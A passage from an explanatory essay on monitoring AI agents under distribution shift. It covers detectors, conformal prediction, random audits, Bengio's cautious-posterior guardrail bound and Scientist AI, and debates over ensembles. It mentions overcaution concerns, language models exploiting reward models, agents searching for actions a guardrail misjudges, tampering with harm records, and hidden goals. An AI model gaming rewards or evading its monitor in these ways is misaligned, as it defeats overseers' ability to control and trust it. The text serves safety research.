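| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second remedy restored much of the variety and improved calibration but made detection worse. More disagreement helps detection only if it appears on the inputs that should be detected.

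The second remedy worked better with 32 last layers on a stronger network trained on all ten classes. Its AUROCs were 0.858 for unfamiliar photographs similar to the training data and 0.912 for very different images. However, the same network's highest class probability, without an ensemble, gave 0.859 and 0.909. Last-layer ensembles depend on frozen features that already distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and when the features do this, a single network's confidence may detect unfamiliar inputs just as well.

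### A separate detector

The best separate detector in this comparison measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest training examples. Its AUROCs were 0.887 and 0.934, higher than those of any last-layer ensemble, but it has to store the features of the whole training set. It would still flag 43 percent of the familiar photographs in order to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones that are similar to the training data. When most inputs are familiar, that would be too many false alarms for any team to review.

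Gillis and Spadon also studied detectors called orthonormal certificates, which are linear functions trained to give values near zero on familiar features, so a large value should indicate an unfamiliar input. On the small network, this score ranked house numbers as more familiar than the training classes, with an AUROC of 0.22. Dividing the score by the length of the feature vector raised the AUROC to 0.51. The same change raised it from 0.68 to 0.87 and from 0.81 to 0.92 in two stronger networks, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.30 in a fourth. A team without examples of house numbers could not have known which score to use.

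### When nobody anticipated the shift

Suppose an agent starts using a tool that did not exist when the team calibrated its monitor. Temperature scaling and ordinary conformal prediction might still give good results, as rescaling did for the new car shapes, but this is not guaranteed. Weighted conformal prediction has no examples of the tool to weight. A last-layer ensemble or separate detector will detect the tool only if the existing features happen to represent what is different about it.

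Adaptive conformal prediction still guarantees coverage, but only as a long-run average. Fixed rules such as those of Zhong and colleagues also keep working, because they don't depend on a learned probability. For example, a rule that forbids deleting files outside one folder also applies to a new tool, provided the system can tell which files the tool will delete. But rules cannot prevent harms that their writers did not foresee, such as sending private data through a permitted channel.

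Random checks also still work under any shift, because they do not use the monitor's scores, but they find harmful commands only after those commands have run. Suppose a person checks a random 1 percent of the commands that the monitor allows. If the monitor allows 2,000 commands from the new tool and 5 percent are harmful, the person checks about 20 and has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one harmful command. By then, about 100 harmful commands have already run.

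For serious harms, a team can therefore have the monitor ask by default before running a command. The monitor would skip the question only for kinds of command that have already passed about 3,000 reviewed cases without a failure. Fixed criteria, such as the program and the folders involved, should define these kinds, because a learned measure of similarity could mistake a new tool for a familiar one. The monitor would ask many more questions at first, and it could still miss changes within a kind that the criteria do not capture.

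## Would such a posterior make a capable AI system cautious?

A monitor that refers every new kind of action to a person will soon do so too often if it watches a system that takes thousands of actions a day. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants monitors to judge more actions automatically, using a posterior over theories of the world instead of one over a classifier's weights. Each theory explains how the data came about and predicts what an action would lead to. There is a proof that such a monitor can limit the risk of harm even for unfamiliar actions, provided that the true theory is among those it considers and the posterior is exact. But no one has yet shown that neural networks can approximate that posterior closely enough for theories of realistic size.

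### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes that the system keep every theory that fits the data and refuse an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. The prior favours short theories. A theory that takes L bits to write down has a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

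Keeping several theories matters because the data often cannot show which is true. Suppose server logs show that machines often failed on days when engineers ran a certain repair command on them. The command may cause failures, or engineers may run it on machines that are already failing. If the logs do not record which came first, collecting more logs will not show which explanation is right. Ordinary training may still produce a model that predicts confidently from just one of them.

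This rule is stricter than the cost-based one, which uses the average probability of harm. Suppose a theory with posterior probability 0.98 gives an action a 0.0001 chance of harm, and a theory with posterior probability 0.02 gives it a 0.5 chance. The average is about 0.01, but the worst case is 0.5. The average is correct only if the posterior probabilities are, but 0.5 is a valid upper limit on the chance of harm even if they are wrong, as long as one of the two theories is true.

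### The bound and its assumptions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Rank the theories from most to least probable given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

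true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

for every action and at every time. The proof is short:

1. Let W be one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. On average, W does not rise as data arrive.
2. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability therefore never falls below δ times its prior probability.
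3. That is more than α, and the combined probability in the definition is at most 1, so the true theory always counts as plausible.
4. The maximum on the right therefore includes the true theory's own estimate and cannot be lower than it.

The bound doesn't require the data to be independent draws from one distribution, so it still holds under the kind of change that breaks calibration and ordinary conformal prediction. It holds only because the true theory must already describe what happens after the change, so a theory that is right only about today's tools doesn't count as the true one.

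The most demanding assumption is that the true theory has a non-negligible prior probability. If that probability is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. When the leading theory has half of the posterior, up to about 1,400 theories can then count as plausible, and any one of them can block an action. If the true theory takes 20 bits to state and has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, the limit rises to nearly 15 million. A theory covering everything an agent might affect would take far more than 20 bits. If the true theory has no prior weight, the theorem gives no bound. With independent data, the posterior then settles on the theories closest to the truth overall, which can still be wrong about harm.

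Bengio's original test multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then checks whether any product exceeds a threshold. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this test, in which the risk is at most the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior probability. With the figures above, guaranteeing a risk below 0.001 would require every product to stay below 0.0000005.

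They also consider two theories, one in which the harm variable is 1 when harm occurs and another in which it is 1 when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probability does not change. If the records fail, the data will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories count as plausible until the records fail. The system can therefore avoid the first act of tampering with the records, provided the correct theory classifies tampering as harmful.

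### A test with an exact posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. There are only 1,024 possible patterns, all equally probable at the start, so software can compute the exact posterior. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a limit. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most dangerous.

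The theorem gives a guarantee here only if α is below 1/1,024. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With intermediate values, the results were much like those of a guardrail based on the posterior predictive. The agent sometimes earned less with more explosions and sometimes earned more with fewer. With large values, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true risk was 0.5.

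The posterior predictive guardrail, which simply averages over theories, had no explosions at strict cut-offs, so it worked about as well as the cautious rule. But the conditions were ideal for averaging, because the posterior was exact and the true theory had as much prior weight as any other. The experiment does not show what would happen if the prior gave the true theory very little weight, which is the case the cautious rule is meant for.

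Even a guardrail given the hidden pattern allowed frequent explosions when its limit was a 0.1 risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit carry a combined risk of 93 percent. Likewise, 1,000 commands that each have a 0.001 chance of causing harm have a 63 percent chance of causing it at least once. A system that acts often therefore needs a much lower limit per action than one that acts rarely.

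### Approximating the posterior with neural networks

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One network, the world model, would generate causal theories. A second, the inference machine, would answer questions by approximating the average prediction of those theories. The uncertainty is over theories that a network writes out, whereas Bayes by Backprop and its successors represent uncertainty over the network's own weights.

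The plan relies on amortised variational inference, in which a network is trained to approximate answers that would otherwise take a long computation for every question. One such method, the GFlowNet, trains a network to build objects piece by piece, generating each one with probability proportional to a given score. If three theories have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the network should generate them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, whereas ordinary reward maximisation would always generate the first. In this plan the score is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, so a network with zero training error everywhere would sample from the exact posterior.

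The inference machine can then train on artificial data generated from the theories. Unlike a network that imitates a fixed set of human answers, it should improve with more computation even without new observations. But this training only brings the inference machine closer to the posterior and can't add evidence missing from the original data.

Bengio considers missing theories the most dangerous kind of error. Including a wrong theory mostly makes the system too cautious, and more training can correct slightly wrong probabilities. But a network that never generates a particular theory gets no signal that the theory is missing. Suppose the exact posterior gives probability 0.9 to a theory that predicts no harm and 0.1 to one that predicts harm with probability 0.5. The average probability of harm is then 0.05. If the network only ever generates the first theory, it estimates zero, and its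 error measured on its own samples can also be zero. Mean-field inference has a similar weakness.

Bengio suggests searching more widely during training and making sure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. Then, if a person could have predicted a harm from a published theory that fits the data, the system should be able to predict it too. This would help with known dangers but not with new ones that no published theory covers.

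When the plan appeared in 2025, researchers had used these methods only for specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, that June with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

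### The 2026 safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design so far. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Before training, software would rewrite most source texts as records of who said what. For example, "the bridge is safe" would become "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the bridge is safe. The paper lists what this rewriting must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

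A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. For example, an increase from −8 to −6 raises the probability of harm from about 0.0003 to 0.0025.

The paper's main theorem concerns hidden goals instead of ignorance:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were 1 in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a difficult harm would take many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. These are plausibility arguments, and neither R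 nor C has been measured.

The theorem also measures danger relative to the posterior, not to the real world. If the data contain too little information to reveal a hazard, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it. The paper does not cover such mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them. The earlier bound is therefore the more relevant of the two for a monitor facing an unfamiliar command.

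### Is this better than an ordinary ensemble?

Researchers disagree about whether Bengio's proposal would improve on training several networks and acting cautiously when any of them predicts harm. Critics say each trained network is already roughly a draw from the posterior, so N networks can rule out probabilities of harm above about 1/N.

The 1/N figure is roughly right if the networks are drawn independently from the posterior. If the posterior predictive probability of harm is p, the chance that all N networks give a probability near zero is at most about (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance is still about 37 percent when p = 1/N, so such agreement rules out only values of p above about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. This limit is 26 percent for ten networks and 0.3 percent for a thousand. Some critics base the 1/N figure on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, but for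 a thousand networks that gives a weaker limit of 3.9 percent. The tighter limit requires every network to give a probability near zero.

A threshold of 0.001 would require about 3,000 networks, for the same reason that it requires about 3,000 harmless test commands, but ensembles of large models usually have fewer than ten. An explicit posterior could therefore be most valuable for severe harms, where even a theory with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should affect the decision.

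The weaker step is treating trained networks as draws from the posterior. Wild and colleagues showed that the distribution of a plain ensemble's members depends on where training leads, and can differ greatly from the posterior. The 1/N limit then applies to the outcomes of training rather than to theories weighted by their plausibility. Scientist AI would not necessarily do better, because its generator may also miss theories.

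Critics also doubt that probabilities far below 1/N would be usable. For example, the theory "harm occurs whenever a person would not understand what is going on" might fit all the labelled data. If it has a posterior probability of 0.005, it alone pushes the average above 0.001 for every action that people cannot check. The system would then stop in the cases where its help is most valuable. Some defenders reply that indecision is acceptable in an early system if it does research rather than handling emergencies. But developers might respond to constant refusals by relaxing the threshold until the system becomes useful, which would remove the guarantee. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that limiting this overcaution is an open problem.

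The second dispute is about whether the networks would generalise in the same wrong way. Critics say that with the usual prior over network weights, most networks in the posterior will learn the same misleading pattern as an ordinary ensemble. Defenders answer that neural networks tend to settle on one pattern and drop others that fit equally well. In a well-known case, an agent learned to collect a coin in a video game where, during training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

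"Get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training data equally well, so their relative posterior probability equals their relative prior probability. If training finds "reach the end" 99.9 percent of the time, an ensemble of five has only a 0.5 percent chance of containing "get the coin". A prior over short descriptions might give both rules substantial weight, and a system that kept both would detect the conflict when the coin moved. A posterior can therefore preserve a rule that an ensemble misses, as the defenders argue, but the gain in this example comes from changing the prior, and a more accurate posterior under the old prior might not help.

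Some critics suggest training an ordinary network to favour the better prior instead. The network could then learn a better rule, but a single network would still give only one answer about the coin. Others suggest adding a small Bayesian layer on top of a large frozen model, but a similar method made almost no difference in the sleep study by Sørensen and colleagues.

### Knowing whether a theory predicts harm

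A system can have the right theory and still fail to extract what that theory implies about harm. If a thief tampers with a camera so that its images look normal, a theory that predicts those images may still represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Critics argue that this problem accounts for most of the difficulty and that better posteriors do little to solve it.

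Bengio's answer is to have the network write its theories in terms people can understand and to keep several interpretations of harm at once. Keeping several interpretations resembles using an ensemble of harm detectors, and it works only if one interpretation is right and the others do not block everything. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem, because a network could hold information internally that it never writes out.

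Critics also worry that every network in the posterior could have hidden goals, so their agreement would not be evidence of safety. Defenders reply that a world model does not need goals. They compare it to a model of the rules of chess, which are much easier to learn than how to play well. One could train such a model, check how often it is wrong, and use it to test whether a chess program can lose within a given number of moves. What the model has learned can still cover positions that are unfamiliar to the chess program.

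The comparison works best for narrow safety rules, such as a ban on copying files to an outside computer. Predicting whether a business plan will eventually hurt someone may require a model of nearly everything the plan affects, including other people's strategies. Critics suspect that such a model would need to reason like an agent. The 2026 theorem is an attempt to answer them, but the answer depends on R and C being small.

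### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

A guardrail usually checks actions that another system has chosen to achieve a goal. If that system searches for actions that score well and pass the check, it will tend to find ones the guardrail misjudges. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same effect in agents that plan with a learned world model and find "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

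Suppose several networks score 1,000 equally good actions, and the system takes the action with the highest average score. Each score contains an error specific to that network, with standard deviation 1, and an error shared by all the networks, with standard deviation 0.5. All errors are normally distributed and independent across actions.

| Networks | Expected overestimate for the chosen action | Part due to the shared error |
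|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 56% |
| Unlimited | 1.6 | 100% |

Adding networks to the ensemble helps only by averaging out errors that the networks do not share. Penalising disagreement steers the search away from actions that the networks score differently, but not from actions that they all overrate.

The closest experiments come from language model training. A reward model is a network that learns from human preferences to score answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores. With too much of this training, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They scored each answer by the lowest of its five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among them. When the system picked the highest-scoring of many answers,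 this nearly eliminated the problem and improved quality by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning it reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

In that test, an error that the five reward models shared with the larger one would not have counted as an error. Also in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward models. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, presumably because they shared fewer errors. But all members still shared some biases, such as a preference for answers formatted as lists, and the language models learned to exploit them.

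New labels can correct a shared error, whereas adding members trained on the old labels may not. Wolf and colleagues reported in 2025 that the problem tended to shrink when they repeatedly retrained reward models on fresh feedback about the language model's latest answers, although the gains diminished with each round. A team can collect such feedback on bad answers with little harm, but to learn about catastrophic actions in the same way, it would have to let them happen.

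In theory, the Bayesian bound holds for every action at once, so an agent cannot, by searching, find an action that is dangerous under the true theory but safe under every plausible theory. With a neural approximation, this protection is no longer certain. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a safety margin based on the network's estimated error, but the error limit behind it holds only with high probability, so exceptions are possible. An agent under pressure to get its actions approved would search for those exceptions, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem.
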